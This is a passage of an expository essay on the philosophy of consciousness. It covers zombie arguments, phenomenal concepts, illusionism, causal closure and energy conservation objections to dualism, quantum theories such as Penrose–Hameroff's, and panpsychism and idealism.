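Chalmers also replies that a real possibility lies behind every example like that of water and H₂O. When people conceive that water isn't H₂O, they are imagining a possible world where a different liquid, usually called XYZ, fills the lakes, and their only mistake is to call it water. A real possibility should therefore lie behind zombies too. We can't have misdescribed a conscious creature as a zombie, because any creature that seems to itself to be conscious is conscious. So there is a possible world with our physics and no experience, unless we have misdescribed the physics.

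Chalmers accepts that physics may describe what matter does but leave out what it is in itself. If so, a world with the same physics could lack whatever inner nature gives rise to experience. He therefore concludes that either physicalism is false or matter has a hidden nature that accounts for consciousness. The second option is close to panpsychism, and few physicalists would find it reassuring.

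### One brain state under two concepts

Since Brian Loar's work in 1990, many physicalists have tried to explain why consciousness should be an exception, because just insisting that it is one would look like special pleading. Their explanation, known as the phenomenal concept strategy, is that the gap lies between two ways of thinking about a brain state, and that the state itself is entirely physical. A phenomenal concept is one that a person applies to an experience while having it or recalling it, as in "this feeling".

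Loar compares such concepts with the ability to recognise a kind of cactus without knowing any botany. John Perry compares them with "now", because a person could know the date and time of every event in history without knowing what time it is now. David Papineau compares them with quotation marks that have the experience itself inside them. On all these accounts, no physical description entails that "this feeling" applies, even if the description and the concept pick out the same brain state.

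In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet apply the idea to each argument. Mary lacked the concept of what red is like, so when she leaves she has a new thought about a fact she already knew. Zombies are conceivable because we cannot work out from any physical description whether "this feeling" applies to them. The explanatory gap persists for the same reason. Physicalists who use this strategy therefore accept that Mary gains knowledge and that zombies are conceivable, but deny that either shows anything about what exists. The strategy also makes better use of Churchland's point about wiring, because Mary may need to have been in the relevant brain state before she can acquire the concept.

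Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can work. He asks whether we can conceive of a zombie that lacks whatever feature is supposed to make phenomenal concepts special.

1. If we can, the physical facts don't explain the feature, and physicalists have replaced one gap with another.
2. If we can't, zombies have the feature too. But a zombie's belief that it is conscious is false and ours is true, so the feature can't explain what we know about ourselves.
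3. Either way, the strategy fails.

Carruthers and Veillet reject the claim that zombies would be in a worse position than we are as far as knowledge goes. Chalmers allows that two people can be in the same position in this sense even if their beliefs are about different things. Someone on a planet whose lakes contain XYZ instead of H2O can think "water is refreshing" and be as right as we are, because "water" means XYZ there. By the same reasoning, a zombie's "this feeling" might refer to one of its own brain states, and its beliefs about that state could be true. Murillo-Lara objects to the same part of the dilemma on different grounds, arguing that zombies can't have a kind of mental state that we have and so are the wrong creatures to test the strategy on.

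Carruthers and Veillet's reply is consistent, but it requires us to say that a zombie would know itself, in its own way, as well as we know ourselves. Chalmers finds it obvious that we know something more, namely that we are conscious. Physicalists who also find this obvious will have trouble using this defence.

### Denying that anything is left over

In 2016 Keith Frankish gave the name illusionism to the view that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. Daniel Dennett had long defended a similar view. According to illusionists, the brain monitors its own activity in a simplified and misleading way, which leads us to believe our experiences have special felt qualities. Illusionists agree that people notice injuries, hate them and want them to stop, but deny that pain has any further quality for science to explain. They therefore reject the claims that functional explanations of consciousness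 leave something out and that Mary learns a new fact about other people's experiences. They also deny that a zombie would lack anything we really have.

A common objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Illusionists answer that the illusion consists of false judgements about our own states, so it doesn't require the felt quality they deny. Chalmers objects that this quality obviously exists and is what a theory of consciousness has to explain.

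The best case for illusionism comes from the zombie argument. Chalmers's zombie twin would write papers insisting that it had experiences physics couldn't explain. Physical events in its brain would be enough to produce those papers, and if physics is closed, as Chalmers supposes, the same events are enough to produce his. So people's claims to be conscious have an explanation that doesn't mention phenomenal consciousness, and it is then hard to see why we should trust those claims. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation might undermine the evidence we get from watching other people, but thinks that each of us still has evidence from our own case. He concedes that the dispute usually comes down to intuition at this point and adds that most people share his, but this gives him little support because illusionists also predict that most people would share it.

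Jackson gave up the Mary argument for a related reason. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he proposes a rough rule that our opinions shouldn't go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Mary comes to know what red is like through purely physical causes, so by this rule what she learns should be physical too.

In 1982 he had held that qualia have no physical effects. He defended this view by pointing out that one newspaper's report of a football result is good evidence of what another newspaper printed, much as in the case of the barometer and the storm. He later decided that the comparison fails, because we learned how newspapers work from their effects on us, whereas qualia, on this view, never affect anything physical.

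Jackson also tried to explain why Mary seems to learn something non-physical. We usually find out how things in the body relate to one another by collecting many facts and putting them together. He suggests that experience gives us this kind of information all at once, so we mistake it for information about a simple inner quality. In *Mind And Illusion*, he says he has "capitulated" to the majority, who side with science when it conflicts with intuition.

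Jackson's reason for changing his mind matters more than the fact that he did, but it assumes that nothing non-physical affects the brain, which dualists who follow Descartes deny. Chalmers's criticism of theories that explain consciousness as a form of representation also applies to Jackson's new account. "Representing red" could mean responding to red things in the right way, but explaining that may not explain experience. It could also mean having an experience as of something red, which nobody has yet explained physically. Levine has moved in the other direction. Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* describes him as increasingly doubtful that physicalism can provide the explanation he asked for in 1983.

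### If the arguments succeed

If Chalmers is right, the laws of nature still link experience to the brain. The faces that Josef Parvizi's patient saw would have changed just as they did, and propofol would still work as an anesthetic. Researchers could still look for the neural correlate of seeing red.

Chalmers wants researchers to study the brain, since their results would help to identify the psychophysical laws he proposes. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he suggests that people looking for these laws compare their own experiences with their brain activity, use other people's reports as indirect evidence, and choose the simplest laws that fit. But he says that the usual methods of neuroscience are "simply the wrong sort of methods" for explaining why there is experience at all.

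DeBrota and List argue that ordinary science describes the world from no one's point of view, and so can't explain consciousness, which exists only from someone's point of view. Adding non-physical properties, as Chalmers does, isn't enough in their view, because these would be further items in an impersonal description. When List looks at his beige computer screen, it is a fact for everyone that List is seeing a beige screen, but "I am seeing a beige screen" is a fact only from his point of view. They take seriously the idea that reality includes such first-personal facts, though they acknowledge that most scientists and philosophers regard "I" as just a way of referring to a person.

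Whether these arguments defeat the brain-first approach depends on what its supporters hope to achieve. Crick and Koch set out to find a neural correlate, and none of these arguments suggests that they couldn't. Some physicalists also hope that neuroscience will one day explain why there is any experience at all. They will be disappointed if Chalmers is right, but also if the defenders of phenomenal concepts are right, because on that view consciousness is physical and the explanatory gap still remains. To defend their hope, these physicalists have to argue that the gap is an illusion or that it will close when we know more.

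Levine's paper also raises a more practical worry. Suppose we meet aliens who behave exactly as we do when hurt, but who have a hydraulic nervous system with "D-valves" instead of C-fibres. Pain might be C-fibre firing, in which case the aliens don't feel it. Or it might be either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening, in which case they do. Everything we could learn from humans fits both hypotheses equally well. If we knew why C-fibre firing feels as it does, we would know which of its features mattered and could check whether the aliens had them.

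The gap therefore causes trouble even for researchers who care only about the mapping problem. They can largely ignore it while they study people, whose brains are much alike, but not when they ask whether an octopus feels pain. Becoming dualists wouldn't help, because they would still have to decide whether the law of nature links pain only to C-fibres or also to D-valves.

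## Minds acting on brains and quantum proposals: the evidence from physics

Dualists who follow Descartes think that when someone decides to raise an arm, a non-physical mind changes what the neurons do. This is partly a claim about how matter moves, so evidence from physics and physiology should bear on it.

### Elisabeth's question

Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in May 1643 how the soul could steer the "bodily spirits" that people then believed worked the muscles. In her letter, which the website She Thought It quotes in Lisa Shapiro's translation, she reasoned that how a thing moves depends on the push it gets, the manner of the push, and the shape and surface of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and having a shape requires taking up space. But Descartes had said that the soul takes up no space, and she did not see how an immaterial thing could touch anything.

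Descartes compared the soul's action to heaviness, which people of his time thought was a quality that moves a stone downwards without anything pushing on it. Elisabeth replied that she would find it easier to believe that the soul had matter and extension than that an immaterial thing could move a body.

William Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, calls this by far the most damaging objection to substance dualism, but he doesn't think it is fatal. Lycan, a materialist for forty years, wrote the paper to test his own side's arguments. He points out that nobody ever claimed minds move bodies the way billiard balls move each other. Philosophers have no agreed theory of causation. On one popular kind of theory, thirst causes a movement if, roughly, the movement would not have happened without the thirst. That could be true even if thirst is immaterial.

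Lycan also suggests that dualists drop Descartes's claim that the mind has no location, and say instead that it is where it seems to be, in the head behind the eyes. Two physical things can't occupy the same place at once, but an immaterial mind and a brain perhaps could, as Isaac Newton had already suggested. Giving the mind a location would also help with the pairing problem. Imagine two minds that always think exactly the same thoughts at the same time, one of which moves Anna's arm while the other moves Ben's. It is hard to say what connects the first mind to Anna if neither mind is anywhere, but if the first mind is in Anna's head, the obvious answer is its location.

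However, a mind that has a location and acts on the matter there starts to look like a field that physicists haven't discovered. Lycan would still call it immaterial, because it has no mass or charge and isn't made of particles. Whatever we call it, we can ask where it acts, how strongly, and whether anyone has found signs of it.

### The argument from causal closure

Today's physicalists rely less on Elisabeth's question than on the principle of causal closure. Lycan summarises an argument by the philosopher David Papineau:

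1. Conscious events have physical effects.
2. All physical effects have sufficient physical causes.
3. The physical effects of conscious events do not always have two separate sufficient causes, one physical and one conscious.
4. So conscious events are physical events.

Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water. According to the first premise, her thirst helps to cause the movement. According to the second, events in her nerves and muscles are enough to cause it. According to the third, the movement does not have two separate causes that are each sufficient, as a man's death would if two snipers shot him at the same instant and either bullet would have killed him. If all three premises are true, her thirst must be one of the physical causes.

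Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) defends an objection to them that goes back to William James. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured creatures that enjoy eating over creatures that find it agonising but eat anyway, so it would be a remarkable coincidence that we mostly enjoy what keeps us alive and dislike what injures us. Kent takes this as a reason to think that consciousness does something physics does not yet include. But physicalists can use the same argument, because if thirst is a brain process, it has whatever effects that process has.

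Lycan thinks a dualist could instead reject the third premise and say that all our voluntary actions are like the shooting. He finds the idea "silly and stupid", but says the only objection to it is that it is needlessly complicated, and he thinks simplicity should count only when rival theories are otherwise about equal. I think he is too generous. If the physical causes were enough by themselves, the woman would have reached for the glass even without the thirst, but most people who believe that the mind acts on the body believe that it makes a difference to what the body does.

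Quantum physics complicates the second premise, causal closure, because many quantum events seem to have no sufficient cause. Physicalists can restate closure as the claim that physical causes fix the probability of every physical event. A non-physical mind that changed those probabilities would still violate closure.

### How good is the evidence for closure?

Barbara Montero and Papineau write that by the middle of the twentieth century, physiologists had established that all physical effects have physical causes, "even in bodies and brains". Their argument is inductive and rests on the fact that physiologists studying nerves found membranes, ions and chemical messengers, but no special mental or vital force. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley reproduced the shape and speed of a nerve impulse with equations for the flow of ions across the membrane.

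Alin Cucu, in *Turning the Tables*, objects that nobody has done the research needed to establish closure. Neuroscientists have traced the activity before a voluntary movement back from the muscles through the spinal cord and the motor areas of the cortex to the front of the brain and the basal ganglia, which lie deep inside it. Cucu asks what makes the first neurons in this sequence fire faster, and says he knows of no study that has looked for a complete physical answer.

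He then considers some possible answers. Hormones seem to act too slowly. An unusually fast molecule might knock a protein in the cell membrane into a different shape, but he thinks this happens too rarely. The chemicals he says could open the relevant channels directly are drugs and poisons from outside the body. Quantum events probably don't occur at the right times. He concludes that no known mechanism explains the first firing without violating the conservation of energy, and that we should expect such a violation if a non-physical mind acts on the brain.

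Cucu is right that physiologists have not traced every cause of a decision, but his failure to find a mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one, for the reasons Churchland gave about arguments from ignorance. He also assumes that some neuron has to fire first, but neurons in a living brain are constantly active and affecting one another. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that this background activity drifts up and down and helps to start a movement when it happens to cross a threshold. On that view, no single neuron starts the movement.

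Cucu replies that we would still need to explain why the brain is in a different state just before a movement, and that the mind might be causing the drift. Random fluctuations could also cause it, and Cucu's own figures suggest that these are common. He cites an estimate that each release site in the connection between a frog's nerve and muscle spontaneously releases a packet of chemical messenger about once every 100 to 1,000 seconds. He also says that a neuron can have connections with up to 10,000 others. If each connection had one site that behaved like the frog's, a neuron receiving 10,000 connections would get 10 to 100 spontaneous packets every second. The rate in human brains may differ, and one packet is usually too little to make a neuron fire.

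Closure is therefore a well-supported generalisation, but nobody has checked in detail whether it holds for decisions. Cucu says mental influences could be gentle enough for physiologists to have missed them. That would explain why physiologists have found nothing odd, but it also means their experiments don't support his view.

### Does a mind that moves matter break the laws of physics?

Gottfried Leibniz raised a different objection in the 1690s. As he understood Descartes, the soul changes the direction in which matter moves but not its speed. Leibniz pointed out that momentum, which includes direction, is conserved too, so the soul could not do this without disturbing the laws of nature. Modern critics usually talk about energy instead. Daniel Dennett wrote that many people regard this conflict with standard physics as the "inescapable and fatal flaw" of dualism. Their argument is short:

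1. If dualism is true, energy is not conserved.
2. Energy is conserved.
3. So dualism is false.

"Dualism" here means any view on which something non-physical affects the body, so the argument also applies to some property dualists. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* gives the example of someone who thinks the deliciousness of pizza helps make people take a second helping, beyond what their bodies would have done without it.

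J. Brian Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, accepts the first premise but argues that the second begs the question. A child's swing gains energy when a parent pushes it, and nobody thinks that this refutes physics. The swing's energy stays constant only if no outside influence changes it. For a system of particles, physicists write:

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t

Here E is the system's energy and L is the Lagrangian, usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, from which physicists derive the equations of motion. If L does not explicitly depend on time, the right-hand side is zero and E stays constant. If a mind acted on the particles at three o'clock but not at four, L would explicitly depend on time, and the energy could change at three o'clock.

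The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if and only if the laws of physics stay the same over time. So claiming that energy is always conserved in the brain is nearly the same as claiming that no outside mind acts on it, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Conservation is also local, meaning that the energy in a region changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary. A mind therefore can't get around the law by removing energy from one part of the brain and making the same amount appear in another. Locality also means that a small violation in a brain would stay small. The philosopher Mario Bunge feared that physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse if minds could create energy. Pitts replies that conservation would still hold wherever no mind was acting.

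Physicalists could defend the second premise by induction from all the systems where people have found energy to be conserved. Pitts answers that these are mostly systems like steam engines, where no dualist expected a mind to interfere. Descartes, who considered animals' bodies machines, would have expected conservation in stomachs and elbows too.

Measurements of whole people don't help much either. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed room for days and found that the energy they took in as food matched the energy they gave off to within about one per cent. A resting person gives off around 100 joules a second, so an error of one per cent could hide one joule a second. Opening an ion channel in a neuron takes very roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so one joule would be enough to open about 10¹⁹ of them. Atwater's experiments therefore exclude only a mind that supplies far more energy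 than it would need to affect the brain.

Some dualists have looked for a loophole in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because physicists disagree about how to define the energy of gravity itself. Pitts argues that the theory makes their position harder to defend. Its equations are consistent only if the energy and momentum of everything that acts on matter balance in a certain way at every point. In the simplest case, where the mind's influence is a single number at each place and time, Pitts calculates that this number must be the same everywhere and always. A human mind does not act equally at all places and times, so its influence would have to be zero. This objection does not assume that minds have no effect, but Pitts leaves open whether more complex cases would give the same result.

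*How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (Cucu and Pitts, 2019) examines several attempts to make mind-brain interaction conserve energy and argues that they fail. It recommends that dualists admit that energy is not conserved where the mind acts, and that critics look for evidence in the brain. Pitts thinks such evidence probably exists, and cites the neuroscientist Peter Clarke, a Christian who was not a reductive materialist. Clarke thought neuroscience left room, at most, for a soul that acts on the brain in a few special matters such as free will.

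### What a materialist's doubts show

Lycan concludes that materialism is not significantly better supported than substance dualism, at least by the arguments. He remains a materialist anyway and admits that he does not proportion his belief to the evidence.

Besides Papineau's argument, Lycan criticises one that David Lewis and David Armstrong developed separately in the 1960s. They said that "pain" means whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes wincing and crying out. If neuroscientists discover that a certain kind of neural firing fits this description, then pain is that firing. Lycan objects that someone who isn't already a materialist would say pain is, first of all, what feels like pain, and that we learned its causes and effects from experience.

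He also defends dualists against the charge that they can't explain why brain damage impairs reasoning and emotion. Descartes knew that the mind depended in detail on the brain. Perhaps an immaterial mind needs a brain to turn meagre sensory signals into rich experiences, and to help it think, much as most people need a calculator for a long sum. This resembles the detailed version of the filter hypothesis and has the same weakness, since dualists could just as easily have expected much less dependence on the brain.

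Lycan sets a high standard, because he wants arguments that ought to persuade someone who is already a dualist. Evidence can favour a view without meeting that standard. If minds acted on neurons, physiologists might well have noticed activity in a nerve cell that physical causes could not explain. Each time they find none, interactive dualism becomes a little less likely, unless its supporters had predicted effects too small to notice. Lycan's paper is a good answer to anyone who thinks Elisabeth or Leibniz refuted dualism, but he says little about how much the accumulated evidence from physiology should count.

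### Changing the odds at a synapse

John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for research on how nerve cells communicate, thought a mind could best intervene at synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, an arriving impulse can cause the sending cell to release a packet of chemical transmitter, but often it releases nothing. In 1992, Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed that whether a packet is released depends partly on quantum chance.

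The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) calls theirs probably the most concrete proposal for how present-day quantum mechanics might matter in the brain. It has roughly these steps:

1. An impulse arrives and prepares the synapse to release a packet.
2. Something about as light as an electron faces an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. In quantum mechanics it may still turn up on the other side, which physicists call tunnelling.
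3. If it gets through, the synapse releases the packet. The model gives this a probability between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with measurements.
4. An intention raises the probability for a moment.

The first three steps are ordinary physics, whether or not they are correct. Eccles used the fourth to explain how the mind could act on the brain. He imagined that consciousness consists of elementary units, which he called psychons, each acting on a bundle of neural fibres with many synapses. He thought the mind would not have to supply any energy, because it would only change the odds of something that could have happened anyway. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, he says that critics who appeal to conservation laws are still relying on nineteenth-century physics.

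Beck and Eccles gave no further justification for the fourth step, and it isn't clear that quantum mechanics permits it. The theory gives only the probability that a particle will tunnel on a given occasion, and this probability depends on physical facts such as the height of the barrier. Lowering the barrier could raise the probability, but it would generally change the energy too. A mind that raised the probability without changing anything physical would violate the rules of quantum mechanics.

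Such a mind would have detectable effects. Suppose a synapse would normally release a packet on 30% of impulses, and an intention raises this to 40%. In 1,000 impulses we would expect about 300 releases without the intention, give or take 15, and about 400 with it. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference. Eccles could reply that the mind chooses which impulses succeed but keeps the total at 300. It would then have to coordinate many synapses to produce a useful movement, and their releases would coincide more often than we would expect from physics alone. Doctors can't record individual packets at thousands of synapses while a patient makes a decision, so nobody has directly ruled out such an influence.

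Henry Stapp, a physicist with a related theory, first proposed that paying attention could hold a pattern of brain activity in place, because frequent observation can stop a quantum system from changing. By 2015 he was suggesting that quantum outcomes in general are not really random, and that the values in observers' minds bias them. He openly accepted that this conflicts with standard quantum theory.

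The neuroscientist David Wilson tested whether a mind could influence the brain within the limits of quantum uncertainty. His 1999 paper, whose abstract Pitts quotes, considers several ways of making a neuron fire, including opening sodium channels and triggering the release of transmitter. Wilson calculated the smallest disturbance each would need and found that it was significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. If he is right, a mind could affect neurons only by violating laws such as energy conservation. Cucu and Pitts recommend that dualists accept such violations anyway.

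Scale is also a problem, because one synapse has little effect on what a person does, and many synapses behaving randomly and independently would just produce noise. Beck later suggested ways random events might produce an orderly pattern across many neurons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unsolved problem.

### Penrose, Hameroff and the 25 milliseconds

Roger Penrose also thinks quantum events matter for consciousness, but his theory doesn't require a separate mind to influence them. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding must go beyond following rules, and therefore beyond anything a computer could do.

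Churchland notes that mathematicians generally disagree with Penrose about what Gödel's result implies for the brain. One common objection is that we can see that the Gödel statement for a set of rules is true only if we know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules, if any, that govern their own reasoning. Churchland also finds it unclear how Gödel's result relates to an experience such as smelling cinnamon.

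If Penrose is right about mathematicians, ordinary quantum randomness won't help, because a computer can simulate a random process. He needs new physics, and he looks for it in a gap in quantum theory. A particle can be in a superposition, which roughly means being in two places at once. When someone measures it, they find it in one place. Physicists call this change collapse, and they disagree about whether or when it happens.

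Penrose proposes that gravity causes it. According to general relativity, mass curves space and time, so a mass in two places at once would have to curve them in two different ways. He thinks that this is unstable and lasts for about

t = ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. One can think of E roughly as the energy it would take to pull two copies of the object apart against their own gravity. The heavier the object, and the further apart the copies are, up to a point, the larger E is and the sooner the superposition collapses.

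Stuart Hameroff, the anaesthesiologist who worked with Penrose, suggested that this happens in the microtubules inside neurons. Their protein units, called tubulins, would be in superpositions of different states, and each collapse across many neurons would be a moment of consciousness. Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, gives a rate of about 40 such moments a second, in step with the brain's gamma waves. That is one every 25 milliseconds, so

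E = ħ / t = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ J

The typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is a trillion times this energy. By the same formula, a droplet of water two or three thousandths of a millimetre across would stay in two well-separated places at once for about as long. In the 1990s Penrose and Hameroff estimated that a 25-millisecond moment would need about 20 billion tubulins. On their assumptions, E grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, so a moment lasting half as long would need twice as many.

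The choice of 25 milliseconds depends on a link between gamma waves and consciousness. Experiments by Michael Pitts and colleagues on seeing without reporting made that link look weaker. Losing the link would not refute the theory, since the formula allows other durations, but it would remove a reason for preferring 25 milliseconds.

### Could a superposition last that long?

Physicists keep quantum computers extremely cold and isolated because stray interactions destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. Penrose and Hameroff acknowledge in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* that the brain, being "warm, wet and noisy", seems at first glance a bad place for a quantum computer. Their proposal requires the tubulins to stay isolated until gravity causes the superposition to collapse.

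In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly interactions in the brain would destroy such a superposition. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had modelled the wrong kind of superposition, and they corrected his calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these estimates:

| Estimate | How long the superposition lasts | Compared with 25 milliseconds |
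|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Less than 10⁻¹² seconds | At least 25 billion times too short |
| Hagan and colleagues, corrected model | 10 to 100 microseconds | 250 to 2,500 times too short |
| With further assumptions from the theory | 10 to 100 milliseconds | Long enough over most of the range |

Tegmark's calculation rules out the version he modelled if his assumptions about the brain are right. The reply shows that other versions might survive, but only under assumptions that need their own evidence. These are all calculations, and none shows that such a superposition exists in a living neuron.

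Later theoretical work on other systems found that a constant supply of energy can sometimes restore quantum connections as fast as noise destroys them, so a hot, wet environment does not by itself disprove the theory. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan reported in 2013 that microtubules vibrate and conduct electricity in ways one might expect of large quantum systems. Matti Pitkänen analysed these results in detail and doubted that they were enough to confirm the theory.

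### Looking for collapse underground

The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a similar formula before Penrose, along with equations for how collapse proceeds. According to these equations, collapse constantly jostles particles, and this should make charged particles give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks most cosmic rays. In 2021 they reported less radiation than predicted by the simplest version of the theory, in which the size of an atomic nucleus's quantum state determines how far its mass is spread out.

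Spreading the mass out more could save Diósi's equations by reducing the radiation, but it would also reduce E, so a given number of tubulins would take longer to collapse. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues worked out the consequences for microtubules and concluded that Penrose and Hameroff's theory is highly implausible if it relies on this simple kind of gravitational collapse.

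Penrose does not think that collapse has to produce this radiation, and he has never given full equations for how collapse happens. The underground experiment therefore rules out a natural way of completing his theory, but not the formula for t. Without full equations, however, it is hard to say what other experiment would count against the theory.

Experiments have also weakened the case for collapse theories that do not involve gravity. Kent says that only small ranges of parameter values remain possible for the most widely studied models, which he now thinks are very likely wrong. He still has a "strong hunch" that physicists will find something deeper than quantum theory.

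### Rats, xenon and microtubules

If consciousness depends on microtubules, drugs that act on them might change how easily an anaesthetic works. In 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues reported testing this by giving rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that makes them turn over when placed on their backs. The researchers used the loss of this reflex as a sign of unconsciousness.

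This is some evidence that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, but much weaker evidence that quantum states are involved. Neurons use microtubules to keep their shape and transport materials, so a drug that stabilises them could affect anaesthesia in several ways that don't involve quantum effects. The result counts against the view that microtubules have nothing to do with anaesthesia, but it is compatible with the view that anaesthetics mainly affect proteins in the cell membrane and that microtubules play a smaller part. Churchland said that the evidence favoured the membrane proteins, though she was writing long before this experiment.

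A 2018 study of mice is more suggestive of a quantum effect. Na Li and colleagues compared forms of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, that have almost the same chemistry but different nuclei. The forms whose nuclei have a quantum property called spin were weaker anaesthetics than those without it. If other laboratories confirm this, researchers will need to explain how nuclear spin could affect an anaesthetic. The explanation might not involve microtubules, and the experiment did not test whether gravity causes collapse.

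Another theory that doesn't involve gravity comes from the physicist Matthew Fisher, who suggests that the spins of phosphorus nuclei in certain calcium phosphate molecules could stay linked for hours or even days and affect the release of neurotransmitters in several neurons at once. Replacing some of the calcium with different forms of lithium should change how long the link lasts. Some animal experiments have found that different forms of lithium have different effects, which fits Fisher's theory. If the theory is right, neurons use quantum physics in a surprising way but are still physical systems that follow the known laws.

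In 2025 Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, argued that experiments now support a quantum basis for consciousness in microtubules. But *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, a review from the same year, says that physicists still debate whether quantum phenomena have any connection with consciousness. *Quantum biology*, a review from May 2026, calls Penrose and Hameroff's hypothesis "highly debated" and finds more concrete evidence for quantum tunnelling in the ion channels that neurons use for signalling. However, tunnelling would help an ion through a channel in the same way whether or not the animal felt anything.

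DeBrota and List recall Chalmers's joke that people connect consciousness with quantum mechanics because of a "Law of Minimization of Mystery". Both are mysterious, so perhaps they have a common source. Churchland made a similar complaint, comparing quantum coherence in microtubules to "pixie dust in the synapses" and asking how it would help explain, for example, why people hallucinate or why they don't notice the blind spot in each eye. Penrose and Hameroff's formula gives the length of a conscious moment, but it does not determine whether that moment contains the smell of cinnamon or the sound of a bell.

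## Theories that treat consciousness as fundamental, and whether they can be tested

If Chalmers's zombie argument is right, experience can be part of a physical world only if matter has an inner nature that physicists don't describe. Panpsychists think matter has such a nature, and that it is experience. They and idealists can accept every finding about neurons, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against either view. Integrated information theory (IIT) also starts from experience, but it includes equations, and its supporters make predictions about brains.

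### What an electron is in itself

Physicists describe an electron by properties such as mass and charge. Its mass is a matter of how strongly it resists a push and how it attracts other things through gravity. Its charge is a tendency to attract some particles and repel others. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1927 that descriptions like these cover only what matter does. A person could likewise learn every rule for moving a bishop in chess without finding out whether the piece is wood or ivory. The astronomer Arthur Eddington added a year later that we do know something more about one piece of matter, our own brain, because we have its experiences. Galen Strawson and Philip Goff have revived the argument in this century. It goes roughly like this:

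1. Physicists describe what matter does, not what it is in itself.
2. Something must do these things, so matter has an inner nature.
3. The only inner nature anyone knows directly is experience, which belongs to the matter in our brains.
4. The simplest guess is that the rest of matter has the same kind of inner nature, in a far simpler form.

Unlike Russell, Strawson concludes that electrons have experiences, partly because he thinks experience could not arise from matter that had none. The usual counterexample is water, which is wet although no single molecule is. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci uses it in an essay quoted on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. Strawson replies that wetness is just a matter of how molecules slide past one another, so anyone who knows how they move can see why water is wet, but nobody can see in this way why neurons should give rise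 to experience.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued against panpsychism by saying that if particles had conscious properties, experiments should have revealed them. Goff replied that mass, charge and spin are forms of consciousness, so there are no additional properties for experiments to find. This also gives panpsychists an answer to the argument from causal closure. If charge is a form of experience, experience does whatever charge does, and physicists have not left out any causes.

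But no experiment could then distinguish Goff's electrons from unconscious ones. Pigliucci asks why there should be anything more to an electron than its physical properties, and compares the search for its inner nature to medieval talk of essences. He also asks why that nature, if it exists, should be consciousness. The third step offers only a weak answer, because brains are a tiny and very unusual share of the matter in the universe, and generalising from them to hydrogen relies almost entirely on simplicity.

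### Twelve men and a sentence

One of Coyne's readers imagined stirring Goff's brain with a whisk. Goff would lose consciousness, although all the electrons would still be there. Panpsychists agree, because they too think that a person's experience depends on how the brain is organised. They need to explain how any organisation could turn many faint experiences into one rich one.

William James had described what is now called the combination problem by 1890. He imagined twelve men, each given one word of a sentence. However they stand, and however hard each man thinks about his word, nobody thinks the whole sentence. Goff later put the problem in a form that resembles the zombie argument. We can conceive of all the particles in a brain having their tiny experiences without the person having any experience of their own. If conceiving of zombies is a reason to reject physicalism, this looks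 like a reason to reject panpsychism too.

One proposed answer is that a special relation, phenomenal bonding, can join experiences into a larger experience. Goff argues that we shouldn't expect to understand this relation. We can't observe it from outside, because physicists describe only structure, and we can't find it by introspection, because each of us is aware of only one mind. Perhaps it is the inner nature of a familiar relation, such as nearness in space.

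That is consistent, but it names whatever would solve the problem and then explains why nobody can say more about it. Panpsychists would not accept the same answer from a physicalist about whatever links neurons to experience. The suggestion about space also implies that any two things form a conscious whole, including a teapot and the table under it. To avoid this, a panpsychist needs a relation that holds between the parts of a waking brain but not between a teapot and a table.

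### One mind that comes apart

Bernardo Kastrup's analytic idealism avoids the combination problem by starting with a single mind. Kastrup holds that there is one universal consciousness, and that individual minds are parts of it that have become cut off from the rest. In his view, the physical world is how the activity of this universal consciousness looks to those individual minds, and a living body, including its brain, is how one of them looks from outside.

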